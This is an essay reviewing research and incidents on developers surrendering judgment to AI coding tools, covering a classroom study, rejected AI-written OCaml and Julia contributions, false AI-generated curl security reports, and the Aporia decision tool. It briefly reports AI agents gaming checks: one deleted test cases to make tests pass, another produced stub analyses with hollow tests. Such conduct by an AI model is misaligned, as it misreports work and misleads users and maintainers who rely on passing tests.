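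The autumn 2025 course taught software architecture, which concerns the main parts of a system and how they fit together. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application from a list of general requirements. They had two weeks to design it and two weeks to build it, then a four-week second phase to rework and extend it. The teachers encouraged them to use AI from the start, especially for writing code, hoping this would free up time for design. Students had little established guidance on how to use AI, and they tried out tools such as GitHub Copilot and Google Gemini for themselves.

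Students warned before the first deadline that they could not meet it, so the teachers allowed a grace period and reduced the requirements for the second. Between the phases, the teachers also gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. They taught students to research the problem, review a written plan, and only then generate code in small steps, checking each one.

### Surveys, focus groups and themes

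Students answered a survey at the start of the course and another after each phase. After the project, the researchers held four 90-minute focus groups (moderated group discussions) with two teams in each, covering eight of the 16 teams. They excluded teams with personal conflicts or members who had not contributed, so the discussions provide little evidence about such teams.

Cassee and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis on the transcripts and the open survey answers. A researcher using this method reads the material repeatedly, labels passages and builds the labels into themes, treating their own judgment as part of the analysis. One researcher labelled 1,775 excerpts and discussed the interpretation with the others. The researchers developed two themes, surrendering judgment to AI and applying human judgment, and several students appear in both.

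The method is good for finding out how students remember a project and what reasons they give. It can't show how many students surrendered their judgment, and the researchers did not try to count them. Another researcher might have built different themes from the same transcripts. The study also had no comparison group without AI and did not test comprehension, so students' claims to have understood the code are unverified.

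### Surrender and deliberate delegation

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The term comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), whose experiments used reasoning puzzles. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies it to software development. Storey, who also worked on the Victoria study, contrasts surrender with cognitive offloading, the deliberate delegation of a defined task, such as checking spelling, to a tool. A developer can also surrender on purpose, for example to meet a deadline, but still loses understanding by doing so.

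Surrender, unlike over-reliance, can happen even when the output is correct. A student who accepts fifty correct changes without reading them has not over-relied on any of them, but is now unfamiliar with that code and will find it harder to judge the next change, which may be wrong.

### How the teams got stuck

Many students started with little knowledge of the technologies they needed, and 20 of the 43 had no web development experience. One called just starting a JavaScript project "a big barrier". AI got them started by setting up the tools and producing a first working version. One student found this "extremely helpful yet confusing", because the AI was creating code while the student still didn't understand what the team was doing.

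At this stage, skipping checks had few visible consequences. When a focus group moderator asked students what they did with information they could not validate, one said they would try to keep going and another said, "Cross your fingers". Four others nodded. The students already knew that the AI could be wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning.

Students in all the focus groups denied that AI had made their architectural decisions. Yet one student wrote in a survey that they had used it to find out which files a working back end needed and what to put in them. Cassee and colleagues point out that this choice largely determines the architecture. In such a case, the AI supplies the framing before the team realizes there is a decision to make. The quoted denial and survey answer come from different students, though, so they don't show that either student misjudged their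 own work.

The teams ran into trouble when something broke. One student, identified as FG50, described a problem with Docker, a tool that packages a program with the other software it needs so it runs the same way on different computers. The team could not give the AI all the relevant information, and FG50 thought this might have confused it. It began giving made-up answers, one bad answer led to another, and the team ended up with "a much bigger problem than what we started with".

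FG50 was asked whether they had checked the AI's information when they were stuck. They said one of their first steps had been to try a different AI model, because time was short, and that it gave similar answers. Agreement between two models is weak confirmation if both receive the same incomplete description. ChatGPT's apparent agreement with P3 in the three-hour laboratory study was weak confirmation for a similar reason.

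FG50's account doesn't identify the original fault, so it is hard to say which check would have found it. If the team had a version that still started, they could have gone back to it and reapplied the changes one at a time. After each change, they could have seen whether the program started without relying on anyone's explanation of the fault, and a failure would have pointed to the latest change.

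Switching models worked better for another student, whose requests to a database kept failing because a time was in the wrong format. The first model gave several explanations and fixes, all wrong, and the second found the cause immediately. The student could check both models' answers against the database, which accepted the request only when the format was right. Cassee and colleagues count this as deepening reliance too, because the student could not work out the problem. That seems a little harsh, as the second model explained the cause and the student may have learned from it.

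### Why the reliance deepened

The cost-benefit model of checking helps explain why these students checked less as their need to check grew. Every unread change adds code, which makes the next check slower (a higher c). It also leaves the student knowing less of the system, which makes that check less likely to find an error (a lower d).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an error stays at 0.2 and an unnoticed error wastes 10 hours. Early on, a half-hour check that finds half of all errors saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 hour on average, which is more time than it takes. Two months later, the check takes three hours and finds one error in five. It now saves only 0.4 hours on average, so asking the AI for another fix looks like the better choice.

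In *Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era*, Shakil, Brabrand and Denny (2026) examined 260 student team repositories and found that the typical codebase grew from about 3,400 lines in 2021–2023 to about 10,000 in 2024–2025. They did not observe AI use directly, so the growth may have other causes.

Motivation also fell. Students said they were ashamed of relying on AI, and that their work felt empty or not their own. A student who no longer cares about a project has less to lose from an error in it (a lower L), which would further weaken the case for checking. But the evidence that surrender caused the emptiness is weak. The student who called four months of prompting "pointless", which led others to describe their own detachment, was experienced and claimed to have reviewed all the AI's code. Some students also thought the project had no purpose.

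In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) reports a similar pattern in 621 diary entries by 207 students on an eight-week team project in Sweden. Some students had accepted code that worked, then struggled to understand even its simplest syntax when they needed to change it. Ahmad describes a loop in which students rely on AI because they lack knowledge, and so never build the knowledge they need to check its output. Like the Victoria accounts, the diaries are self-reports, and Ahmad did not measure the loop.

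By week eight of an entrepreneurship course, one student team could not make simple changes without breaking something, and blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together. Storey calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt" and uses "intent debt" for the lack of written reasons and goals. A team with both can't recover the reasons for its decisions from its members or its documents.

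The loop may also occur at work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners, suggests that surrender can result from lost understanding as well as cause it. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one practitioner described having the AI analyse and fix a bug, then running tests to see whether existing features still worked. This keeps the software working without anyone on the team having to learn how it works.

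### Three conditions that pushed students towards surrender

Cassee and colleagues identify three conditions in the students' accounts: unfamiliar technology, delivery pressure outside their control, and an expectation that they use AI. The last two could reinforce each other. The one student who reported using no AI in either phase thought it was unfair that students essentially had to use AI to finish on time.

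The study can't separate the effects of these conditions, because the whole class had the same deadlines and the same encouragement to use AI. Students did differ in how familiar they were with the technology, and the researchers conclude that knowledge, rather than pressure, distinguished the accounts of students who kept their judgment. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that novices struggle with large, open-ended projects even when they have the skills. They expect junior developers to face the same three conditions in their first jobs, but did not study any such developers.

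### How students kept or regained their judgment

Some students had the necessary knowledge from the start. The student who reviewed all the AI's code had used nearly the same technologies on a work placement. Another delegated in Storey's sense, giving the AI only tasks they already knew how to do and correcting its mistakes.

P41, a member of one team, wrote that they had "vibe coded" to the extreme, taking whatever the AI produced without caring about it, until this "failed spectacularly" shortly before the first deadline. In the second phase, the whole team spent three hours watching video tutorials on NestJS, the framework behind their server code. They concluded that the AI could not handle NestJS without more structure from them, and used it less from then on. Three hours is a small part of a semester, but these students already knew how to program.

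Students also changed how they worked with the AI:

- **Small, testable steps.** One student pointed the AI to the documentation and had it build a feature in portions, testing after each, which makes an error easier to trace.
- **Editing the plan first.** Another asked for a plan with reasons and changed it before the AI wrote any code. This is a chance to reject a wrong framing while doing so is still cheap, but only for someone who knows enough to see that the plan is wrong.
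- **Starting again.** Students learned to recognise when a chat had gone astray. For one, the sign was that the AI kept repeating an answer without fixing anything. A new chat discards the earlier wrong answers, although a user who describes the problem in the same way may bring the mistake back.
- **Asking for explanations.** Two students asked what each line or step did. This may help them follow the code, but it isn't an independent check.

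One of Ahmad's students had a stricter rule, which was to rewrite the AI's code and make sure they understood it before using it.

It is unclear how much these habits helped, because students reported them after the teachers had eased the deadlines and taught a better way of working. By then, everyone also had weeks of practice with the technology. One student said the lighter workload left time to research things instead of just asking the AI to do them. Another, P37, felt more in control with short chats and written instructions for the AI, but still relied on it heavily because there was so much code to produce.

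### Why the closed survey questions missed it

After each phase, students rated their agreement with five statements about AI's effects. Almost all agreed that it had saved time or helped their team reach its goals. The only sign of a problem in the ratings was that 15 of 37 respondents after the first phase, and 14 of 38 after the second, disagreed that AI had helped them learn software architecture. Cassee and colleagues found the signs of surrender only in the open answers and the focus groups.

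Most of the statements were about results, which a team can get from code that none of its members understand. Two were more relevant, but the answers to them are ambiguous. One was about the effort of verifying and correcting the AI's output, which is low both for students who get good output and for those who don't check it. The other was about AI's influence on architectural decisions, and students can't report an influence on choices they never recognised as architectural.

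High satisfaction in a survey is therefore poor evidence that users have kept control of their work. Cassee and colleagues cite a larger survey of a project course in which 84% of students used generative AI and over 90% of those found it useful. Some of these students may have understood their code well, but the figures don't measure that. Frequency of AI use is also poor evidence. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that heavy users can keep their understanding by checking and explaining what they accept, while a single critical component that nobody understands can cause serious trouble.

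Closed questions about behaviour can do better. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a questionnaire, tested on well over a thousand responses, that separates "thoughtless" use of AI from reflective and cautious use. Asking people how well they understand their code can also help, since higher self-ratings went with higher quiz scores in Balepur and colleagues' website experiment.

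People may be reluctant to admit to careless AI use while they are still doing it. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports interviews with 14 students. Seven described handing whole tasks to AI in the past, but none of the 14 reported using it uncritically at the time of the interviews. Students in the Victoria focus groups may also have found it easier to be honest because the project had already ended.

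Students can less easily overstate their understanding when asked about a particular piece of work. The focus groups opened with each student recalling one architectural decision or feature from their project. A teacher could go further and ask a student to predict what a small change to the code will do, then make the change. Storey considers an unexpected result a reliable sign that understanding has slipped. Code review can uncover the same problem, but according to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, only if reviewers ask about the reasoning behind a change as well as what the code does.

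## Open-source submissions their authors could not defend

Few people outside the student teams asked them to explain their code, but anyone who submits work to an open-source project has to answer questions from people who know the system well, usually in public. Two such exchanges concerned a large addition to the OCaml programming language and a series of security reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Both are well known because they went badly, so they don't show how often such submissions fail.

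### 13,000 lines for the OCaml compiler

A debugger needs information that links a compiled program's machine instructions to its source code. Many compilers supply this in a format called DWARF, as OCaml's *Chapter 21 Native debugging (gdb, lldb)* explains. In November 2025, an OCaml user who could not debug his programs properly on a Mac decided to have AI write the missing part. He had more than 30 years of programming experience but was not a compiler developer.

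Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote most of a pull request for native macOS debugging in OCaml. OpenAI's agent Codex reviewed the results and wrote roughly the last tenth, when Claude kept getting stuck. The user announced the work on OCaml's forum in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. He said he had not written a line himself but had supervised the agents for several days and stopped them from taking shortcuts. He also said that he would not have known how to implement the feature before, but could now "follow, understand and reason about" the implementation, and he asked people to bring any issues to him. The pull request had more than 13,000 lines, according to 21CTO's summary of the dispute, *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*.

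Nobody on the forum tested his claim to understand the code, for example by asking what a particular change would do. Some of his posts support the claim a little, since they show he knew that the debugger still displayed certain kinds of data in the wrong form and that he could have had one component written in C++ instead of Python.

In *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, a forum thread from before the submission, someone asked why he was using version 4 of DWARF and not version 5. He appears to have answered "Something about the macOS linker crashing" and added that version 5 was less widespread. This reads like a half-remembered explanation from somebody else, possibly the agent. By the time he announced the finished work, it used version 5.

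### The wrong name in the files

The new files named a developer at the trading firm Jane Street as an author. He had not written this pull request, but he did contribute to OxCaml, the firm's extended version of OCaml, which already had DWARF support. Asked about the credit, the contributor replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." (joshua stein (2025) copied the reply into a note on his website.)

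Someone who knows nothing about compilers can still notice a stranger's name in a credit line. By his own account, the contributor checked whether the agents had done the job thoroughly, which a credit line does not affect. But the line was the plainest sign that some of the code might have come from elsewhere. A more innocent possibility is that the agent imitated the project's existing files and copied a credit line from one of them. He could have found out which had happened by asking the developer.

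An OCaml developer who had been doing similar work then wrote that the contribution seemed to be "largely a copy" of OxCaml's. His evidence included parts missing from both, such as debugging information for OCaml's object-oriented features. Shared omissions are stronger evidence of copying than shared features, because two programs that produce DWARF for the same language will have a lot in common but need not leave out the same parts. Such omissions aren't proof, though, because a second author might well skip the same difficult feature.

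The contributor responded by asking an AI to analyse where the code came from, and it reported substantial differences from OxCaml. (21CTO attributes this query to the credited developer, but the contributor writes that it was his own.) Scientists in O'Brien's interviews made the same kind of circular check when they asked ChatGPT whether its own code was right. Substantial differences also do not rule out copying, since someone can copy code and then alter it heavily. Comparing the files with OxCaml's public source code would have given better evidence, because an ordinary comparison tool can find matching lines without having to explain their origin.

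A contributor who doesn't know where code came from can't promise that the project is allowed to use it. OCaml's maintainers worried about this, and LWN, a news site about open-source software, quotes developers of the operating system OpenBSD making a similar objection in 2026. One noted that the submitted work clearly drew on an existing program and that the person offering it had not written it. He could not tell who held the copyright, so he didn't know who could give OpenBSD permission to distribute it.

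### Working code that the project did not want

The debugging support itself apparently worked. The contributor reported that he could pause programs at chosen lines and inspect their variables, and that all the tests passed. Nobody in the forum thread said it had failed for them.

According to 21CTO, the maintainer who closed the pull request gave reasons besides the copyright question. Nobody had discussed the design beforehand, the project had too few reviewers for a change of this size, and someone would have to maintain the code for years. OxCaml's developers were working on the same feature and were not yet ready to contribute it. Running the code could not have revealed any of these problems.

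The contributor had framed the problem as a missing feature, and in those terms he had solved it. "My needs are finally taken care of!" he wrote. But according to a passage he quotes from the pull request discussion, OCaml's developers had known about the need for years, and the difficulty was meeting it while keeping their maintenance burden reasonable. If the project is short of capacity for maintenance and review, 13,000 more lines make the shortage worse, however quickly an agent can write them.

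He had plenty of warning. In *What is the state of DWARF support on macOS?*, he asked about existing work when his own large pull request was "almost ready to go". A developer told him that OxCaml's version would probably reach OCaml the following year and invited him to help with it instead. Another forum member suggested he present his plans to people who knew the compiler before spending more time on them. He had already mentioned the idea to the maintainers and sensed they were against it. But he was running what he called a scientific experiment to see how far he could push AI, and he carried on.

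The agents supplied the code and the credit line, but the contributor chose the task and had independent information about the existing work before he submitted anything. He seems to have believed that good code would be enough. This was therefore not simply a case of an agent misleading its user.

Searching for earlier work at the start would have taken little effort. By his own embarrassed account, one of his earlier pull requests to OCaml had duplicated something that already existed. After the next pull request, another forum member advised him to search for earlier work, or have the AI search for it, before letting it write code. An agent is well suited to this search, and its results are easy to check because they should be links that a person can open. When an agent finds nothing, that is harder to check, so it still makes sense to ask a maintainer.

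After the rejection, the contributor concluded that projects that expect a long discussion first were incompatible with the most efficient way to use AI. He turned to writing his own compiler. Nobody else will have to review or maintain it, so most of the objections to the OCaml work don't apply.

### "Did you read any of this?"

The same contributor also sent a large AI-written change to StaticCompiler.jl, a package that turns programs written in the Julia language into standalone ones. This time the code did not do what its description claimed. In the forum thread about it, *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a reviewer began by asking whether the contributor had read, understood and reviewed the code himself.

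The reviewer then checked some of the new analysis features, and none of those worked as described. The tests seemed only to confirm that the features returned nothing. One function was supposed to estimate how many pieces of code a call might lead to, but it always returned 2, and a comment inside it described what "a real implementation" would do. The reviewer asked, "Did you read any of this?" The contributor answered, "I will have to."

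Another participant tested a feature meant to find where a program reserves memory. He wrote a function that only creates the list 1, 2, 3, which does reserve memory, but the feature reported nothing. It looked for certain function names, and Julia creates a short list like that through a function whose name was not among them. The feature also missed a second one-line example. Both were good independent checks because the participant knew the right answer before he ran them. He also pointed to an existing package that did the same job and gave the right answer on these examples.

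The contributor blamed the agent's laziness. He said he normally kept it honest by asking whether it had taken shortcuts or left any tests empty, but had forgotten to ask at the end. The question is useful because an admission that names a particular file is easy to confirm. But the example prompt he posted asked the agent why it had not implemented the analyses properly. That prompt already contained the reviewers' discovery, so the agent only had to agree. The example doesn't show whether the agent would have admitted the problem to someone who suspected nothing.

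This episode is also a reason to be cautious about his claim to have understood the OCaml code. The two pull requests were separate, and he may have read one much more carefully than the other. But the OCaml reviewers had no way to tell whether his "I understand it" rested on reading the code or on the agent's summary.

### A buffer overflow that curl did not have

The reports to curl were about supposed security flaws. One, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, arrived on December 28, 2023, through HackerOne, a platform for reporting such flaws to software projects. It claimed that an attacker might be able to run their own code on a curl user's computer.

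A buffer is a fixed amount of memory set aside for some data. In the C language, the function strcpy copies text into a buffer without checking that it will fit. Text that is too long overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The reporter had found a strcpy in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open so both sides can send messages. The reporter wrote that someone could trigger the flaw by supplying a value "that exceeds the buffer size", but gave no such value and no output from a crash. The reporter did include a fix, which replaced strcpy with a function that stops at a given length.

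Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described what followed in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024). The report looked better than the average first submission, and the reporter had a decent reputation on the platform. Within 19 minutes of acknowledging the report, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where and how it would happen.

The reporter replied without answering the question. A reader of Stenberg's post noticed that one reply began, "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", even though it was addressed to the triager, the person assessing the report. The reporter most likely pasted the question into a chatbot and sent back what it wrote, though Stenberg says he doesn't know for sure that a language model produced the replies. Another reader said the reporter became barely coherent when asked why he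 kept addressing a different user. Stenberg kept asking questions, got more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon.

The report was right that the code used strcpy. But another reader pointed out that the surrounding code already checked the length. A WebSocket client also generates the value itself, at a fixed length, so an attacker can't supply it. Anyone who searched the file would find the strcpy, which would seem to confirm the report. The proposed fix would have seemed to confirm it too, because curl would have run without an overflow afterwards, just as it did before. To check the claim independently, the reporter needed to make the unmodified program overflow.

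The idea that strcpy is dangerous may have come from online tutorials rather than the AI. A HackerOne representative told The Stack, a technology news site, that people who want to learn about buffer overflows often follow tutorials that use strcpy as their example of an unsafe function. Someone who has learned this might ask a chatbot to explain the danger of a particular strcpy call and get a fluent explanation of a danger that isn't there. P3 had similarly brought a false belief to ChatGPT.

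Stenberg later published *AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (2025), a list of 36 such reports through November of that year. At least seven concern strcpy. One, from nearly two years after the first, is about the same WebSocket step. Its author disclosed the use of AI, said manual testing had verified every detail, and claimed to have a working demonstration. The summary called the copy unsafe even though it mentioned that the code checked the length earlier.

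### Time, money and bad faith

Most reports to curl had always been wrong. When Stenberg wrote about the WebSocket report, the project had received 415 reports under its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding security flaws. Of these, 64 (about 15%) were real vulnerabilities, 77 were ordinary bugs or similar, and the remaining 66% were neither. He had not found this a serious problem because bad reports were usually easy to recognise. A well-written bad report takes longer to dismiss, and security reports take priority over all other work. By Stenberg's figures, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025.

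The number of reports also grew. The bounty had started in April 2019, so 415 reports is about seven a month. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* (January 16, 2026), Stenberg counted twenty since the start of that year, seven of which had arrived within sixteen hours. Some of those seven were real bugs and took a long time to deal with, but none was a vulnerability.

curl's bug bounty ended on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg described this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes curl's new documentation, which attributes the decision to people's incentive "to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

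If the maintainers are right about bad faith, many of these reports are poor evidence of over-reliance, because a person who knows that a report is false, or doesn't care, has not been misled by the AI. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an unchecked report takes five minutes to produce and has a 2% chance of earning $500. Each report is then worth $10 on average to its sender, so a clear-headed person could decide to send a hundred of them, even though the maintainers may spend hours on each one.

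The WebSocket reporter's motive is unknown. The bounty did not cover that part of curl, which was experimental, so the report could not have earned any money. But the reporter may not have known this, and a good reputation on HackerOne also has some value. Either a false belief or sending reports without reading the rules would explain why someone sent a detailed report about an ineligible feature.

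The record does support the conclusion that the reporter couldn't defend the claim. A sincere reporter who had traced the data through the code could have answered Stenberg's question in a sentence or two, or found while trying that there was no answer.

### When the reporter could check

AI tools were also finding real bugs in curl by then. In September 2025, a security researcher sent the project a long list of possible defects he had found with AI-based code analysers. Most were small, but curl's developers made dozens of fixes as a result. Stenberg has said that not all AI-generated reports are nonsense. Even in his post about the WebSocket report, he expected that such tools would work better some day and that even a small human check would greatly improve their results.

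Both the tools and the people differed, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the researcher's skill. The analysers were built to find defects, while the false reports mostly look like the work of general chatbots given a piece of code. But the researcher also knew what a defect looks like, and he presented his findings as possibilities for the developers to examine. A list of possible defects encourages the reader to look for reasons each might be wrong. The WebSocket report presented its claimed flaw as fact and went straight to the fix.

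By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was describing a different problem. Fewer reports were nonsensical and many were good, but there were a great many of them. He wrote that he was working longer hours than ever before, and he worried about his team. Ending the bounty may have discouraged the worst reports, but its effect is impossible to isolate because the tools had also improved a lot and the project had changed how it received reports. According to CoClaw, a blog, the project stopped using HackerOne when the bounty ended and returned to it in February.

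### Rules that require contributors to understand

Several projects have responded with rules about what a contributor must know. In 2025, LLVM, a collection of compiler tools that many programming languages rely on, already had a policy encouraging contributors to review generated code and understand it well enough to answer questions about it. In *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, LLVM's developers discussed why the policy wasn't working.

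A recent graduate had prompted the discussion by remarking elsewhere that he was using AI to contribute to LLVM, that the code was terrible and that his latest pull request had received more than 100 comments. When the others found out, he explained more carefully that he had planned the change himself, used AI for a first draft and edited it heavily over several days. He said the AI had kept deleting test cases he had added, in order to make the tests pass. He thought the code was poor mainly because he had almost no experience with compilers. At least one developer replied that his case was not a good example of the problem and that LLVM had received far worse submissions.

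One of the most active reviewers of Clang, LLVM's compiler for C and related languages, said he used to guide newcomers who didn't fully understand their changes, because they learned quickly. People he suspected of using AI understood their patches less, improved more slowly and sometimes had AI write their replies to him. There were so many of them that he was giving all newcomers less attention, including those who wrote their own code. This is one reviewer's experience, and he was guessing who had used AI, so he may have noticed only the careless users.

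LLVM's current policy requires contributors, rather than just encouraging them as before, to read and review everything a language model has produced before they ask anyone else to look at it. They can use any tools they like, but they are always the author, are fully accountable, and should be able to answer questions during review. The policy advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand. DevClass, a news site for developers, reports that contributors should answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI and should label substantial AI-generated content. LLVM also forbids agents that submit work without human approval, and the use of AI on issues set aside for beginners. Some in the community called the policy too permissive.

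*575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes a group of Perl projects whose maintainers themselves use AI to draft pull requests, and a human maintainer reviews each one before merging it. The post sums up this policy as "AI assists. Humans decide." The policy gives the duty to understand the changes to someone who already knows the code. But 575 pull requests in three weeks is about 27 a day, and at ten minutes each, reading them would take four and a half hours daily. The post also argues that "It was generated by AI" is no technical objection, because code either works or doesn't. That is true but incomplete, because the OCaml maintainers had good reasons to refuse a pull request that apparently worked.

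OCaml has no comparable language-wide rule. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a 2026 forum discussion, one participant described OCaml's approach as lenient and based on merit. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* (2026) suggests marking AI-written code in the source. Later readers could then see where the code came from, but not whether anyone had understood it.

### Can a project enforce understanding?

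A maintainer can't see whether a stranger understands the change they submitted. Asking questions worked in the WebSocket case because the answers were bad. As models improve, contributors who paste each question into a model will give better answers, and maintainers will learn less from a text exchange about what those contributors understand. Talking in real time, or asking someone to predict the effect of a small change, would be harder to get around, but either would take more of the maintainers' time, which the rules are supposed to save.

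LLVM's developers also disagreed about disclosure. One thought that if reviewers ignore pull requests labelled as AI-written, contributors will learn to leave the label off. Another expected most people to be honest when asked, and said reviewers could use the answer to choose which changes to take on, look for typical AI mistakes and adjust how they mentor a newcomer. He also argued that a formal rule would give reviewers grounds to stop dealing with anyone who lied. curl has gone further, with a policy of immediately banning people who submit AI-generated nonsense.

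A rule requiring contributors to be confident that they understand their code has little effect on those who are sincerely mistaken, which makes them harder to deal with than liars. The OCaml contributor said that he had reviewed the code, could explain it and took responsibility for it. He would probably have told LLVM, honestly, that he met its requirements.

The advice to begin with something small would have been more useful in his case, because a first contribution of 13,000 lines is obviously not small. Rules about size and prior discussion don't require contributors to judge what they know. Modular, the company behind the programming language Mojo, has also debated AI-written contributions. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, one contributor described replacing part of Mojo's standard library. He published a proposal with his reasons, discussed it with several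 members of the community, and built a trial version once they had accepted it. He then submitted the work as a series of pull requests between May 2024 and September 2025. If he had misunderstood what the project needed, the others could have told him before there was any code to review.

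## A planning tool that asks the programmer to decide

Before writing any code, the Mojo contributor could show his proposal to people who knew the library. Someone working alone with an agent usually gets a plan from the agent instead. The agent reads the codebase, writes out the steps it will take and waits for approval. The plan is part of the agent's own account of the system, so a newcomer may have little basis for objecting to it.

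Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, gave programmers a series of yes-or-no questions instead of a plan. They also measured how often programmers held false beliefs about the code they had just submitted, which few studies have done.

### Why people approve bad plans

Any request leaves an agent with many choices to make. Suppose an organiser wants a conference website to control who can see what about each submitted paper. The request doesn't settle whether reviewers may see the authors' names, which they can in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. An agent that assumes single-blind review might mention this in one line of a long plan, or leave it out because the existing page shows the names. The organiser can approve the plan with one click, but to find the assumption they have to read the whole plan with the question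 already in mind.

In *Beyond Code Generation*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues (2025) had five students build small interactive programs with ChatGPT and Claude over six weeks. The models' overviews of their code often left out critical assumptions. The assumptions they did include were typically buried in paragraphs that the students almost never read closely.

Plans can also win trust they don't deserve. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use a simulated agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. Three of the six plans were flawed. He and colleagues scored how well people's trust in each plan matched its quality, with 1 as a perfect match. The average for each group was between 0.75 and 0.97 on the good plans, but between 0.03 and 0.27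 on the flawed ones. Many people, in other words, trusted the flawed plans too. (The flawed plans all belonged to the riskier tasks, so the two groups of tasks differed in more than the plans.)

About half of the participants could edit the plans, and 104 of those 121 people edited at least one. Editing did not make their trust match the plans' quality any more closely. In one task, the agent had combined two actions into a single step and so missed one of the transactions. Nobody who had to use this plan as it was got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. People also made the good plans slightly worse by editing them.

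### From question to decision to test

With Aporia, the programmer states a goal and the tool generates yes-or-no design questions about it. For the conference website, one question might be whether reviewers should see the authors' names. A programmer who doesn't know how to answer can open a detailed view, which gives the arguments and points to the relevant existing code.

Each answer becomes an entry in the "Decision Bank", a list that stays on the screen and can be edited by the programmer at any time. The programmer can also add decisions that no question has covered. Aporia turns every decision into a small set of tests. If the programmer has chosen double-blind review, a test might log in as a reviewer, open a paper's page and fail if it finds an author's name there. The agent writes the code, and the tests help check it. New questions keep appearing as the work goes on.

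Tests made this way are based on the programmer's answer rather than the finished code. Kasibatla and colleagues also did not let the agent edit the tests, so it could not weaken one to make its code pass. This also meant that the agent could not fix the real flaws it occasionally found in the tests.

The questions suit newcomers to the code because many are about the program's purpose, which a newcomer may understand well. In O'Brien's interviews, a research assistant let ChatGPT choose between two attention checks. A yes-or-no question about whether participants who fail should get a reminder to turn up the volume might have helped, because the research assistant knew how to judge that.

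### Fourteen programmers and an unfamiliar conference system

Kasibatla and colleagues tested Aporia with 14 programmers, six of them professional software engineers. All reported at least moderate skill in Python and used AI programming agents at least a few times a week. Each did two 25-minute tasks in NotCRP, a conference management system that the researchers supplied. At the start, any logged-in user could see every paper and everything connected with it. One task was to decide who should be able to see which information and add the necessary controls. The other was to replace a box for typing in a reviewer's username with a filtered and ranked list of eligible reviewers.

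Each participant used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for the other, after a ten-minute tutorial on each tool. The researchers varied which tool came first and which task it was used for. Both tools ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code mostly works by writing plans and only occasionally generates questions for the user.

Neither task had a single correct solution, since a conference can reasonably choose single-blind or double-blind review. The researchers therefore could not mark the code as right or wrong, so they compared each person's description of the code with what the code did.

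### P12 and the open PDF

After each task, participants filled in a survey without access to their code or the running website. For the first task, they had to explain which users could see which information and when. The researchers converted each answer by hand into a grid of separate policies, made a second grid from the submitted code, and compared the two cell by cell.

P12, one of the 14, wrote that administrators could see everything, authors could see everything "except pending reviews", and unrelated users could see nothing. Reviewers could see other reviewers' submissions but not the authors' names. In the table below, the first word in each cell comes from P12's description and the second from the code. A dash means P12 did not describe that policy.

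| Information | Administrators | Authors | Reviewers | Unrelated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF of the paper | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | **no / yes** |
| Status | yes / yes | yes / yes | – / yes | no / no |
| Authors' names | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | no / no |
| Reviewers' names | yes / yes | yes / yes | – / yes | no / no |
| Reviews | yes / yes | no / no | yes / yes | no / no |

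Of the 20 cells, 17 match, two are undescribed and one is a mismatch. The mismatch is a false belief. The undescribed cells may be gaps in P12's knowledge, or P12 may have known about those policies and not thought them worth writing down.

The false belief was about the PDF. P12's code had no access check at the address from which the server delivers the file, so people with no connection to the paper could still get it. If the page hid the paper from them, looking at the page would not have revealed the missing check. P12 could have tested this independently by logging in as an unrelated user and requesting the PDF's address directly. Kasibatla and colleagues do not say which of the two tools P12 used.

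P12 was right about 17 of the 18 policies described. The one mistake exposed unpublished papers to anyone with an account, but it counts no more in the comparison than a mistake about a paper's status would.

Turning prose into cells also takes some judgement. "Except pending reviews" suggests that authors can read the reviews once they are no longer pending. The researchers had a "conditional" value for policies that depend on timing, but they recorded this one as "no", which matched the code. If they had chosen "conditional", P12 would have had a second mismatch.

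### Fewer false beliefs, by 61% or 79%

Participants described about the same number of policies with each tool, and more of their descriptions were accurate with Aporia.

| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code | Statistical model's estimate for Aporia (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described policies that mismatched the code | 4.7% | 12.1% | 79% less likely (45% to 92%) |
| Described policies that matched the code | 94% | 88% | 14% more likely (6% to 23%) |
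| Undescribed policies per person | 1.71 | 2.57 | 33% fewer (60% fewer to 12% more) |

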